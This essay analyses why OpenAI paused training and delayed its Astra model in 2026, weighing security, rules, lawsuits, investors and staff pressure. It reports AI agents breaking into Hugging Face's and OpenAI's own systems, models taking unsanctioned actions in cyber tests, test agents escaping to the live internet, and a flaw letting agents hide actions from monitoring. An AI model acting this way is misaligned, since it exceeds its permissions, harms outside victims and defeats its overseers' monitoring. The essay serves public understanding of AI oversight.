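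On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, saying it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, but judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

The rule explains the two-week pause less well. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the pause covered other models too. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused the training to secure its systems.

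Anthropic had a similar rule until February 2026. It had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it removed that unconditional pledge, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

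On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI, which still had its rule, announced its pause. The companies' public positions differed as one would expect if written rules mattered, but two companies are a very small sample, and Anthropic might have judged its safeguards sufficient even under its old pledge. Anthropic also turned out to have halted some risky work that summer.

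A developer can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching levels that were theoretical in 2023, when most of the framework was written. The new version could be stricter or looser.

### Security and a reliable product

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. The agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and it could hardly keep training on computers it did not fully control. A company in this position should stop as soon as it understands the problem, and restart each piece of work once it has secured the system the work runs on.

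That is largely what happened. OpenAI stopped the exposed work immediately after the incident, then reviewed it piece by piece. In September it stopped training immediately, used teams of agents to test its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training. The hold on the largest run is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI also wanted evidence about how its models behaved.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, however. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised activity by agents in late May, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know how serious the agents' behaviour was. Security concerns therefore led to a long pause only after an outsider had been harmed, perhaps because the harm made the danger clear or because it made the danger public.

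An incident can change a company's calculation even if the penalties stay the same. In the earlier example of a close race, skipping the tests was worth $210 million to a developer, against an expected loss of $50 million from a disaster. If the company concludes after a break-in that disaster is five times as likely as it had thought, the expected loss rises to $250 million, so a developer that expected to pay for the whole disaster would run the tests.

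Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, gives a more commercial explanation, arguing that safety is part of the product and that OpenAI would not last long if it sold unreliable models. This fits the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since a business would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It fits the July response less well, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research only, and OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it. A company worried only about its products could have left its research systems alone.

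### Lawsuits, new laws and investors

A company that fears liability would be expected to stop the kind of work that has already hurt someone and to say as little as possible about the harm. OpenAI stopped such work, but it also published a long account of the break-in, called it a "warning shot", and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Saying nothing might also have been risky, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and European law required reports of serious incidents.

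Officials were active before some of the pauses. The EU gained its power to fine developers on 2 August, and Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The week OpenAI delayed Astra, the Trump administration was briefing companies on its plan for reviewing models before release. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. OpenAI may have hoped that slowing down voluntarily would make stricter rules less likely, but it had also promised three years earlier to slow down.

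California sued OpenAI in mid-November, too late to have caused any of the pauses in the table. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI could have expected to be sued, however, and a pause would help it argue in court that it had taken proper care once it knew of the danger.

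Investors could push a company towards a pause or away from one, because a company about to sell shares wants to avoid a disaster but also to show fast growth. It might therefore choose a short pause, announce it prominently and restart before the sale. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June. Anthropic was also preparing a listing but insisted that it didn't need to pause, so the prospect of a listing cannot explain why the companies took different positions.

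OpenAI was also behind Anthropic in sales, with annualised revenue of roughly $40 billion against $65 billion, and Altman admitted to TIME that it had fallen behind in part of its research. As a company trying to catch up, it had a strong reason to keep training, and it says the new security work caused delays and great cost. A sceptic could still say that OpenAI presented an unavoidable delay as caution, but its pause is some evidence that a company can slow down even when it isn't leading the race.

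### Staff pressure

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI had recently lost senior safety staff, including its heads of ethics and of safety systems.

If staff were the main cause, we would expect OpenAI to have stopped the work that worried its researchers most, even where it had already secured the computers. The hold on the largest training run fits this prediction. In a July letter, employees had asked for ways to slow AI research, and OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the letter, used similar language to explain the pause.

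But Freedman was speaking from outside the company, and no group of employees is known to have threatened to leave unless OpenAI paused. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes another outsider, the technology executive Dan Shipper, who said researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they first thought. OpenAI also lost its chief operating officer, chief revenue officer and head of data centres that summer, so people were leaving for other reasons too. Managers who shared the researchers' fears would have paused without any threat.

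### What difference did Hugging Face make?

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have hidden its role for long without deceiving Hugging Face. The announcement also affected Anthropic, which discovered break-ins after OpenAI admitted its part, some of which had gone unnoticed for months.

A public victim may also explain why OpenAI made a larger show of pausing than Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count partly depends on how the institute tested each model, but it is no evidence that OpenAI's models behaved worse in general. OpenAI did have the larger known attack, however, so the severity of the incident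 could explain the difference as well as the publicity.

The September pause is harder to attribute to publicity, because OpenAI's dates make the new incident the likelier trigger. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on about 20 September, the day of the incident and five days before the press covered the pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites in the summer.

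By September, though, OpenAI was under outside pressure. Officials and journalists were watching it closely, and it had just told the public that it would slow down when its safeguards were inadequate. Another hidden escape could have been much more damaging than the first. The September pause shows that OpenAI could act before a victim complained, but it might not have done so if Hugging Face had never complained.

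Security concerns best explain the timing of the pauses, and OpenAI's own rule explains the delay to Astra. The effects of staff pressure, fear of new law and concern about investors cannot be separated, because all three were present throughout the summer. A secret pause with no recent scandal would be better evidence of a developer's own restraint. Such pauses may have happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of them.

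### How long did the restraint last?

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. That day, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quoted Altman as expecting progress on alignment and safety to set the company's pace "from here on". The next incident came 17 days after the release began.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI barred its training systems from the internet. Its test agents had found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and the company says it fixed these flaws. Outsiders could not verify the fixes before training resumed. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had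 patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

The two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, a little less than the extra month of testing in the earlier example. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but later released GPT-6.2. These facts don't prove that the restarts were premature, since a pause should end when the company has solved the problem, but the company alone decided when it had done so.

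Some of the new precautions continued after the pauses. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored. Its staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. These measures could restrain OpenAI for longer than a two-week pause, unless it relaxes them to save money or time.

### Have the companies let outside evaluators in?

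On 12 September Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Such evaluators could follow a model's training and question the people responsible, whereas outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before its release.

Anthropic has carried out at least part of its commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

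Accenture's independence is doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it. Boeing employees had a stronger conflict of interest when they checked the company's aircraft for the FAA.

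OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models secretly work against the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the systems that monitor its models.
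- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied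 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own evidence, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

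It is also unclear how much outside pressure contributed to the programme. ITPro wrote that politics had forced OpenAI to act, because the company linked the programme to the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought nobody was forcing OpenAI, and the accord is indeed unenforceable, but the threat of stricter rules might still have encouraged the company to act.

The evaluators' main power is to publish their findings, and the developers still decide what to train and release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on those decisions. Apollo's four months run into March 2027 if they began when Apollo announced them. A report in March about a model released in January could embarrass the company but would come too late to delay the release.
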